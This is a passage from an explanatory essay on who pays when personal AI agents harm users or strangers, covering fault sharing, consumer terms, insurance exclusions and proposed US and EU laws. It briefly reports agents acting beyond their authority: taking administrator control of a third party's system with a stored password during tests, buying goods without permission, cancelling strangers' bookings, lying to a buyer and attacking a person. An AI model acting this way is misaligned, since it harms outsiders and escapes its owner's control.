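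**Ben skipped an obvious check.** Suppose his banking app warned him that the account didn't belong to a hotel, and he didn't phone Maya. That would badly weaken an argument that he was entitled to treat the message as hers, which either succeeds completely or fails. In negligence, his carelessness would usually reduce his damages instead. If a court put 40% of the blame on him, a $5,000 claim would shrink to $3,000. Many American states would give him nothing if he was mostly to blame, and a few would do so if he was to blame at all. The British reimbursement rules are more lenient, since a bank can normally refuse to pay only if the customer was grossly careless.

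Courts shouldn't hold Ben to too high a standard. The story about a blocked card gives him a reason to hurry. The message also comes from a friend's real account, perhaps in the middle of an existing conversation, so it passes the checks that people usually learn to make.

Ben's position would be weaker if his own agent had paid without asking him. According to TechRepublic, an agent may buy gift cards for a stranger without the suspicion a person would feel. A court would then consider why he had let software send $5,000 to an unfamiliar account without his approval.

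## Shared liability: dividing a loss among user, deployer and developer

More than one person may be to blame for what an agent does. The user may have given it too much access, the deployer may have left out an approval step, and the developer may have known that the model took risks. A court then has to decide how much the victim can collect from each, and who bears the loss if one cannot pay.

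### Splitting a $100,000 loss

Under **several liability**, each defendant pays only its own share. Under **joint and several liability**, the victim can collect the whole amount from any one defendant, though only once. A defendant who pays more than its share can claim **contribution** from the others. An **indemnity** obliges one person to cover another's entire loss, and usually comes from a contract.

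Suppose a home agent turns on a stove at night, as in Abungu's example, and a guest's burns lead to $100,000 in medical bills and lost wages. A court finds that the user was 20% at fault, the deployer 50% and the model developer 30%. The deployer is a start-up that has gone bankrupt and can't pay anything. (All these figures are invented.)

| Rule | The guest recovers | The user pays | The developer pays |
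| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the missing share reallocated in proportion | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| The same, but the user must indemnify the developer | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

In the second row, the court divides the deployer's unpaid $50,000 between the user and the developer 20 to 30, so the user takes on another $20,000 and the developer another $30,000. Without reallocation, the split would depend on whom the guest collected from. A developer that paid the full $100,000 could claim only $20,000 from the user and would lose $80,000.

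England generally uses joint and several liability, as do the EU's rules on defective products and on compensation for misused personal data. California applies it to financial losses such as medical bills, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages for pain and distress. In Texas, the victim can usually collect everything from a defendant only if that defendant is more than 50% at fault. No defendant in the example is more than 50% at fault, so the guest would recover $50,000. If the user had built the agent at home and was also the deployer, the user would be 70% at fault and could owe the guest the full amount even in Texas.

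Courts set the percentages without a formula, by comparing how careless each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the harm. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share too. A defendant has to contribute only if it is liable to the victim. If the court decided that the developer owed the guest no duty of care, the user would be the only solvent defendant left.

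Several liability is especially hard on people harmed by a hijacked agent. If a jury puts 70% of the blame on an attacker who can't be found, the victim may recover only the other 30%. The American Law Institute recommends that a defendant who should have guarded against that specific crime also pay the attacker's share, but not every state follows this rule.

Victims therefore have good reason to look for another defendant who can pay. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued a company whose software employers used to screen them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Because the case arose under employment law, it would be of limited help to someone burned by a stove.

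### What users agree to

A user may have agreed to bear more of the loss than a court would assign them. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents should owe their users, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four shifted risk to the user, with little difference for paying subscribers. The companies also cap their liability to each user.

| Company | Cap (whichever is greater) |
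| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The last six months' fees, or $100 |
| OpenAI | The last 12 months' payments, or $100 |
| Google | 12 months' fees, or $200 |
| xAI | Fees paid, or $100 |

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", which include operating software on the user's behalf. Users must also indemnify Anthropic, including for legal fees, against claims related to their use of Claude or its actions. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users are responsible for activity on their account and for what ChatGPT produces, but only a business or organisation owes OpenAI an indemnity. The $100,000 result in the last row of the first table is therefore a risk for private users of Claude but not of ChatGPT. Tom, the freelance translator, might count as a business if he used ChatGPT for client work.

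How a user connects to the model can determine which contract applies. Anthropic's US consumer terms cover its own apps, while its commercial terms apply to anyone who uses an API key, the code that lets a program such as OpenClaw send requests to Claude. The version of the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) offered by Anthropic's Irish company also covers individuals' use of API keys.

The caps could matter a lot to a user sued by a victim. Suppose the guest collected the whole $100,000 from the user, who could normally claim $60,000 of it from the developer. If Anthropic's consumer cap applied to that claim, a user paying $20 a month would get at most $120.

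OpenAI also tells users to evaluate output before using or sharing it, and Anthropic warns them not to rely on actions without independent confirmation. Google Cloud's December 2025 business terms for *Gemini Enterprise* make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising agents. A supplier could cite such clauses to argue that a user who checked nothing should bear more of the fault. The user has a good counterargument if the supplier advertised the agent as able to work while its owner sleeps.

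### Why the terms don't bind the victim

The guest never accepted anyone's terms, so neither the cap nor the indemnity reduces what the guest can recover. Anthropic's cap limits only its liability "to you" (the user). The indemnity lets the developer recover from the user what it has paid the guest, but only as much as the user can afford. If the developer has paid the guest $100,000 and the user has $25,000, the developer still loses $75,000.

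Victims who have their own accounts with the developer may have to arbitrate their claims. OpenAI's US terms send nearly all disputes related to its services to private arbitration and rule out class actions. OpenAI could argue that this covers a ChatGPT subscriber harmed by somebody else's agent. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when a man sued over his wife's death after a meal at a Disney World restaurant. It cited the terms of a Disney+ trial he had once signed up for, then dropped the argument after public criticism. Courts don't always accept such arguments. In *Revitch v. DirecTV* (2020), the Ninth Circuit refused to make a mobile-phone customer arbitrate a dispute over robocalls from a satellite-TV company that his phone company had bought after he signed his contract.

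Consumer law can also protect the user. In the EU, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, contrary to good faith. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test, and it stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. A clause that makes a private person repay a multinational for a fault in the company's model looks open to challenge under both. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, expects European and British law to limit broad consumer indemnities, and notes that enforceability in the US depends on the state.

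American courts often require clear wording before they apply an indemnity to a company's own negligence. Anthropic's liability cap mentions negligence, but its indemnity clause doesn't mention negligence by Anthropic. A user in the stove case could argue that the clause doesn't cover the developer's 30% share.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has acknowledged some of this uncertainty in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Companies must file this form before they sell shares to the American public. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the company expects it could face claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn over harm by autonomous agents. It is unsettled whether AI is a product or a service, and Anthropic added that the answer could affect how much it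 has to pay. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

Reuters saw an earlier version of the prospectus in September. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which relays Reuters' account, Anthropic conceded that its contractual caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do. Anthropic also said it was unclear when an agent's action binds the person or organisation that deployed it.

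Companies list remote risks in these documents partly because investors can sue them for leaving one out, so none of this is an admission of liability. Still, a user who receives a demand for an indemnity could reasonably point out that Anthropic doubted whether some of its contractual protections would hold.

The October filing also describes an incident that involved no private user. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached real systems. Almazora reports that one of them used a stored password to take administrator control of a third party's system and viewed someone's personal data. If the system's owner sued, Anthropic and its partner might have to share the damages, depending on who made the error and who should have caught it.

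### Finding the operator and the logs

Someone harmed online may not know whom to sue, because they may see only an account name, as Scott Shambaugh did. Even if an American court makes the platform disclose the account's details, these may lead only to a false name or to an internet provider, which would require a second request. English courts can order an innocent company to identify a wrongdoer under a rule from *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), but the applicant usually pays the company's costs.

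The records of one incident may also be split between the user's computer, which may hold the agent's memory and chat history, the host, which may hold server logs, and the developer, which may hold the model's inputs and outputs. The agent that attacked Shambaugh switched between several companies' models, so he would have had to ask each company for its records. Almazora notes that Anthropic recommends its Enterprise plan, which includes audit logs, to investment advisers. Private users generally have no duty to keep logs until they can expect a legal claim, and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own memory files.

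It makes sense for victims to ask everyone involved to preserve their records immediately. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to do so after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit.

A victim doesn't always need to know how the model reached its decision. In Lior's example, a self-driving car runs a red light, and a court may infer fault without examining the underlying data. A stove that turns on at 3 a.m. might support a similar inference, at least if nobody else could have turned it on. The gym case is harder, because the cancellation shows that something went wrong but not whose carelessness caused it.

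### Small losses and defendants who can't pay

Many losses will be too small to justify this effort. Two hours of a lawyer's time may cost more than a $400 loss, and in the US each side usually pays its own lawyer. Small-claims court is cheaper but won't help much in tracing an anonymous operator. A class action could work if one flaw in a popular agent harmed thousands of people in the same way. Claims over unrelated mistakes would be much harder to combine, because each involves a different user, instructions and loss.

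An injured person who wins a case may still not be paid. A user may have few savings, and a failed start-up may own little besides its code. The model developer is often the only defendant that can pay a large sum, so joint and several liability can make it pay far more than its share of the fault.

Developers can fairly object that they shouldn't have to pay for a careless start-up just because they have money. But if they don't, the loss falls on the guest, who did nothing wrong. In many cases the developer has a contract with the start-up and could refuse to supply it unless it carries insurance, which the guest has no chance to do. This seems a good reason to prefer reallocation to several liability, though it is less convincing for a developer that gave its model away and has no contract with the deployer.

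### Whether insurance pays

The standard American home policy, form HO 00 03, covers the policyholder's liability for accidental bodily injury and property damage. It would probably cover the user's share of liability for the guest's burns, unless an added exclusion applied. It wouldn't cover purely financial losses, such as those of a seller whom the agent misled, and home policies usually exclude business activities. Some insurers sell extra cover for defamation and invasion of privacy. An ordinary home policy therefore probably doesn't cover most of the harm that personal agents do, even if it doesn't mention AI.

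Household cyber insurance mainly pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of restoring a hacked computer. Some policies also cover certain claims made against the policyholder by other people, but a user can't assume theirs does.

A company that deploys agents is more likely to have commercial general liability insurance, which covers injury, property damage and some defamation and privacy claims. Insurers can now remove much of that protection by adding CG 40 47, an optional exclusion issued in January 2026 by the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* explains that the exclusion applies to all of these harms when they arise from generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI includes any trained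 system that can create text or code, which would cover the model in almost any personal agent.

In the UK, a victim can claim directly from a bankrupt company's liability insurer, but the insurer can rely on the policy's exclusions. The start-up's insurer might have paid the guest the start-up's $50,000 share under ordinary cover, but it could refuse if the policy included the CG 40 47 exclusion.

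It is unclear how many policies contain the exclusion. In Insurance Journal (2026), the defence lawyer Alana McMullin says she has seen more and more insurers file for permission to use ISO's AI exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing such exclusions to implementing them. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that at least one insurer has written its own absolute AI exclusion. It also quotes a presenter's warning that the wording in insurers' filings could produce "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". American courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer, so a company whose employee only used AI to polish an email could reasonably argue that it was still covered.

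Other commercial policies may fill part of the gap. Jones Day (2026) thinks privacy claims over biometric technology could be covered by cyber insurance or by errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers technology companies for failures in their products and services. Those claims might include the voiceprint claims against Otter. A developer that requires its deployers to carry insurance would need to check which of these policies they have and what each one excludes.

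## Proposals for changing who pays

Outsiders harmed by an agent often get no compensation under existing law. Legislators and scholars have proposed changes that would make compensation more likely, and a few that would make it less likely. None of the federal bills discussed here has become law. Any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse.

### Four tests for choosing who pays

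Since Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), lawyers and economists have often asked who could have prevented a harm most cheaply. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies this **least-cost avoider** test to AI agents. Haykel thinks the test usually favours making the developer pay, because developers control the design, training data and safety protocols, while most users lack the expertise to change how an agent behaves.

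Three other tests are common. Under **loss spreading**, the loss should fall on whoever can divide it among many people through prices or insurance, so that it ruins nobody. Under the **benefit** test, it should fall on whoever profits from the activity. Under **collectability**, it should fall on whoever the victim can find and make pay. The table shows how all four tests apply to the leak of Priya's diagnosis and to the gym cancellation.

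| Test | Tom's hosted agent reveals Priya's chemotherapy | Bird's agent cancels a stranger's booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest prevention | The supplier, by holding back health details | The booking-software maker, by adding one ownership check |
| Loss spreading | The supplier, through its subscription price | Anthropic or the booking-software maker |
| Benefit | The supplier, which earns fees, and Tom, who saves time | Bird, who moved up the waitlist |
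| Collectability | Tom is easier to find, but the supplier has more money | Bird, because he used his own gym account |

The tests mostly support making the supplier pay for the leak. They give conflicting answers for the cancellation, where the company that could have taken the cheapest precaution was itself a victim. That precaution may not be the cheapest across many incidents, because an agent may encounter thousands of badly built websites, and one safeguard in the model could cost less than fixing them all.

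A law can make a company with money compensate the victim immediately, then let that company recover the cost from someone who could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

### Relying on existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The best argument for this view is that tort law already applies to agents, and judges can adapt it case by case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough for new and complex situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

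Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability under current law, but he told Axios that negligence liability can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. That seems right where victims can recover their losses, but people harmed by personal agents often can't.

Gabriel Weil replies that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and leave no one liable. The gym cancellation may be an example, though the displaced member would probably also get nothing from a human who had cancelled the booking by hand. That similarity is a fair defence of existing law for one booking, but it is less persuasive when a product does the same thing to thousands of people.

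Bessent's description of the policy goes further than the law he relies on. Stanciuc quotes him telling Congress that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that means strict liability, which American courts have not generally imposed on AI developers.

On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Eastland notes that the task force didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so. An injured person can't sue on the basis of this warning. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

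Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. A federal duty could help someone other than the user show that the company owed them care, the first step in a negligence claim, but the claim could still fail if the loss was purely financial. Depending on its wording, the bill might also displace California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy.

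### The AI LEAD Act and its rule for deployers

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), in September 2025. The bill, which went to the Judiciary Committee, would settle in law that AI systems are products. Hawley argues in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, so they should be able to sue the maker of a defective AI.

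Bexis (2025), on a blog about product liability, lists four kinds of claim under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill also counts financial and reputational injury and emotional distress as harm, so it could help Priya, or a seller misled by an agent, in ways that ordinary product liability doesn't.

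The rule for deployers is harder to defend. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a court should dismiss a deployer if the developer is present and solvent and the deployer neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable for everything the developer would have owed.

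This makes sense for an American company that sells a foreign developer's agent. The company chose its supplier and can buy insurance, and the victim would otherwise get nothing. But the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal use, so Tom would be a deployer even though he only subscribed to a finished assistant. If the start-up behind the assistant went bankrupt, he could owe Priya whatever the start-up would have owed her. He could ask the start-up to reimburse him, but it would have no money to pay him.

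The bill could also treat users who build their own agents as developers, because its definition of a developer includes someone who substantially modifies a system for personal use. Rewriting OpenClaw's code might count as such a modification. Congress could avoid both results by limiting these rules to businesses.

Other provisions would more clearly help victims and users. One would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for AI harm unenforceable, which could undermine the $100 caps in consumer terms. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, had recommended that Congress consider limiting how far powerful developers can use indemnities to avoid responsibility. Another provision would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive court papers before offering their systems there.

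Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Supporters can reply that most claims under the bill require a careless design, a missing warning or a broken promise, and that other manufacturers already face such claims. This reply is weaker for past conduct, because the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, and developers can't go back and take precautions.

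### Liability for missing safeguards

Hawley has also introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, which would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute.

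*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US senator's bill on liability for AI agents. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable for hacking damage it knowingly or recklessly caused. Roll Call describes the operator provision as liability for users' reckless deployment, so it could apply to private individuals.

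The bill's main advantage is that a victim wouldn't have to prove that a developer intended the break-in. It is less strict with operators, whose liability depends on recklessness, which usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. Bird probably wasn't reckless the first time, but he might have been if he had then given the agent the same access and task again.

For developers, liability would depend almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable". Several companies have disclosed incidents of agents hacking, so the developer of a capable agent can hardly say it didn't know its agent could do so. Haykel points out that courts have few settled standards for judging AI safeguards, and proposes shifting the burden of proof. If a victim showed that the harm resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume that the developer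 was liable. The developer could rebut this by showing that it had met the standards or, where none existed, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards.

The main objection to the Hawley-Murphy bill is that it punishes carelessness as a crime. Murphy has said executives could go to prison. A developer that fears prosecution might remove security skills that customers use to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Congress could address much of this objection by keeping the "should have known" standard for civil claims and requiring actual knowledge for crimes.

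The bill would do little about leaks and false statements, which rarely involve hacking. Even the displaced gym member would probably have trouble suing unless the bill also removed the hacking statute's $5,000 loss requirement for such claims.

### Strict liability for developers

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further. On 7 October 2026 she released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act for comment before formal introduction, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

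Some invented figures illustrate the economic case for this. Suppose an agent costs its developer $20 a month to run and, even with careful use, causes strangers an average loss of $80 a month. One user values the agent at $60 a month.

Under negligence law, the developer doesn't have to compensate strangers if nobody was careless, so it can charge $20 for the agent. The user gains $40 and strangers lose $80. Under strict liability, the developer has to charge at least $100 to cover its costs, including the strangers' losses, so this user cancels. A user who values the agent at $150 keeps it, and the developer compensates the strangers.

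Strict liability also encourages developers to find new safeguards. Suppose one costs $10 a month per user and reduces strangers' losses from $80 to $50. A developer that must pay for those losses saves $20 by adopting the safeguard. Under negligence law, it has the same incentive only if it expects a victim to learn that the safeguard was possible and persuade a court that it was necessary.

Opponents can reply that agents also help outsiders, for example by answering their messages faster, and that outsiders don't pay for this. Making developers pay for every harm without rewarding them for these benefits could drive useful agents off the market. This is a reason for caution, but a poor reason to make an outsider like Priya pay for harm caused by someone else's assistant.

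A more practical objection is that users may become careless if someone else always pays. The developer of a hosted agent can respond by requiring users to confirm risky messages by default, and by charging more to those who switch this off or claiming a share of the damages from them. It can do much less about someone who downloads its model and runs it at home.

How much the CLAIM Act would help people like Priya depends on which losses the final bill covers. If it imposes strict liability only for physical injury and property damage, it wouldn't help her, because her loss is neither.

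The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a strict-liability bill for American states to adopt. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares building the most powerful models to blasting or storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with precautions. Its bill would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but only if they caused one of the following, in a single event or over 12 months:

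- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

Everyday harms are therefore very unlikely to qualify, even when added together, because the threshold counts property damage and most of what strangers lose to personal agents is money, time or privacy. At $80 a month, each agent in the example causes $960 of loss a year. Just over a million agents would cause $1 billion a year, but most of that loss would not count. Leaked secrets would not count either, even a million of them. A hijacking that wiped files on millions of computers might qualify.

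Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could recover damages without proving negligence or a defect. The Future of Life Institute argues that this is necessary because developers use contracts to pass liability to companies with little ability to test the models. Users and deployers would be exempt from the new strict liability, though the Institute can fairly answer that the bill leaves other claims intact.

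The Future of Life Institute's companion bill on product liability would be more useful for everyday harms. It would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless someone else altered the model in a substantial and unforeseeable way. Developers, distributors and deployers could each owe the victim the full amount, and would then divide it according to what each contributed to the harm.

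### Immunity in exchange for safety measures

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors their systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers or financial advisers, use them. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update documentation of the system's training data, limits and known failures. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently.

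The bill's rationale is that professionals are well placed to catch mistakes in their own field and are already responsible for their advice. If an accountant's agent sent one client's tax return to another, the first client would claim against the accountant. The bill wouldn't protect developers when ordinary people use agents to manage their mail or book classes.

Under SB 813, a California proposal, private organisations chartered by the state's attorney general would certify developers that passed safety audits. Certification would give those developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage.

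Haykel sees several problems with such schemes. Certifiers need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit could be out of date within weeks, and the attorney general might lack the technical knowledge to notice. Developers with the weakest safeguards could stay out. Haykel also mentions OpenAI's early agent Operator, which spent $31.43 on eggs for the journalist Geoffrey Fowler without his permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases. If a leading developer can't be sure its own safeguards work, a certifier will also struggle to be sure of them.

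Supporters of granting immunity to developers who submit to audits can reply that preventing harm is better than compensating for it, and that developers share more information when they don't fear lawsuits. But developers already face little liability for lost bookings and leaked secrets, so immunity gives them little reason to submit to an audit.

Pearson (2026), in a student comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, would instead shield end users from negligence claims because AI is so complex and unpredictable. This is reasonable for someone like Tom, who didn't know his assistant had saved Priya's diagnosis, but it's a poor rule for someone who switches off the approval step or builds an agent with unlimited access to their accounts. If that person's software came from volunteers, the victim might have nobody left to sue.

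### Loyalty, visibility and agent identification

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to admit authorised agents on fair terms, and providers of those agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission. According to a one-page summary from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, agents would also owe their users a duty of loyalty. Warner argues that software with access to someone's email and credit cards should serve that person, not its maker.

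Loyalty to the user doesn't necessarily help anyone else. When Leo's agent tells Nadia that his car has never crashed, it is trying to get Leo a better price. Kolt warns that agents built for "single-minded loyalty" can harm third parties. Warner could reply that lawyers also owe their clients loyalty but still can't lie to a court for them. However, lawyers can lose their licences for lying, and software has no licence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* would address this problem by placing legal duties on the agents themselves.

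Kolt proposes three broader principles for governing agents: inclusivity, visibility and liability.

**Inclusivity** means designing agents to respect more interests than their users' own. Kolt leaves open whose interests should count and how to weigh them, for example when one company's agents represent both the buyer and the seller in a deal. An outsider can't easily enforce a principle this general, so a legislator would have to turn it into narrower rules, such as a ban on cancelling other people's bookings.

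**Visibility** means being able to tell when an agent is involved and what it did. Kolt discusses methods such as agent identifiers, real-time monitoring, activity logs and more access to models for outside auditors.

Liability should compensate victims and encourage care. Kolt doubts that the usual requirement of foreseeable harm suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Kolt also warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones might lead large companies to leave specialised agents to smaller companies that build them less safely.

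An identifier could work like a car's number plate, which doesn't tell passers-by who owns the car but lets the authorities find out. If the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had carried an identifier, he could have asked a court to order the registry to name the agent's operator. A log kept by the provider might then have shown what the operator had told the agent to do.

People who want to cause harm won't register their agents, and some honest users have good reasons to stay anonymous. Websites could refuse unregistered agents, but then they might also refuse registered ones, as Amazon tried to do with Perplexity's Assistant. Warner's bill deals with this by combining its right of access with a requirement that agents show websites they have valid authorisation.

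The bill would still leave outsiders with much less than they need. Providers would have to keep real-time records and make them available to the user (DLA Piper, 2026), but not to a victim. The bill also doesn't address when an agent can legally bind its user (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A local gym's booking site probably isn't a large platform, so the rules might not have applied in Bird's case.

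### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to carry insurance so that the people they injure get paid. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 adapts this to self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to establish whether the fault lay with the car's software, its sensors or its owner.

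In 2020, the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to buy insurance, with compensation limited to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other covered losses. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they weren't at fault. If an outsider had interfered with the system and couldn't be traced or had no money, the operator would have had to pay instead, which would have helped people harmed by hijacked systems. The European Commission didn't adopt this plan.

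Insurance could also give users a reason to be careful. In the earlier example of an agent that sends 1,000 messages a month, confirming the 50 riskiest cut the expected loss by $320. An insurer that could see whether users confirm these messages might charge a user who confirms none $320 more, so spending $25 worth of time confirming them would save the user money.

Compulsory insurance works only if the law makes somebody liable for the loss. A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, so Priya would get nothing from it if neither Tom nor the supplier owed her anything. Insurers are also adding AI exclusions to their policies, partly because they have little data on these risks. A government could respond by starting with low policy limits, or by requiring cover only from companies that host agents for many users.

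Home-built agents would remain a problem because nobody checks whether their users have insurance. British drivers fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and model developers could fund a similar body for agents. Haykel describes a more radical alternative, a no-fault compensation scheme that pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. New Zealand has had one for accidental injuries since 1974, but it mainly covers physical injury. A scheme for personal agents would have to set compensation for harms such as a lost booking or a leaked secret.

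### The directive the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made liability easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, the court could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. For systems that weren't high-risk, such as most personal agents, the presumption would have applied only if that causal link was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

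The proposal treated private users more leniently. The presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to. It probably would not have applied to Tom, but it might have applied to someone who had rebuilt their own agent.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Governments and members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether the EU needed the proposal alongside the AI Act and the new product-liability rules, and technology companies had lobbied for fewer digital laws. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

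Victims in the EU can still use the Product Liability Directive for injury, damaged property and deleted private data, and data-protection law for leaks. For anything else, they mostly depend on national fault rules. French law, for example, is fairly open to claims for purely financial loss, while German negligence law usually excludes them. A seller misled by an agent could therefore win in France but lose in Germany on the same facts. The withdrawn directive would have made it easier to show that carelessness caused the harm, but it would still have let each country decide which losses to compensate.

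### The proposals compared

| Approach | Who pays the victim first | What the victim must prove | Which of the four kinds of harm it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing US negligence law | Whoever was careless | A duty, carelessness, causation and a recoverable loss | All four in principle, but seldom purely financial loss or distress |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, or a deployer or user if the developer can't pay | A defect, careless design, missing warning or broken promise that caused harm | All four, if the product was at fault |
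| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer or the operator | Missing safeguards (developer), or knowledge or recklessness (operator) | Overreach and hijacking that involve hacking, including resulting leaks |
| CLAIM Act draft | The developer | That the agent caused a harm the final bill covers | Potentially all four |
| Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill | The developer of a frontier model | That the model caused catastrophic harm | Any of the four, but only on a catastrophic scale |
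| RISE Act | The licensed professional who used the AI | The professional's liability under existing law | All four, but only in professional work |
| AI AGENT Act | Not settled for outsiders | Not settled for outsiders | None directly, though registration may help to trace an agent's provider |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | Whichever harms the policy has to cover |
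| Withdrawn EU directive | Whoever was at fault | Fault and damage, with help on causation | All four, if national law compensates the loss |
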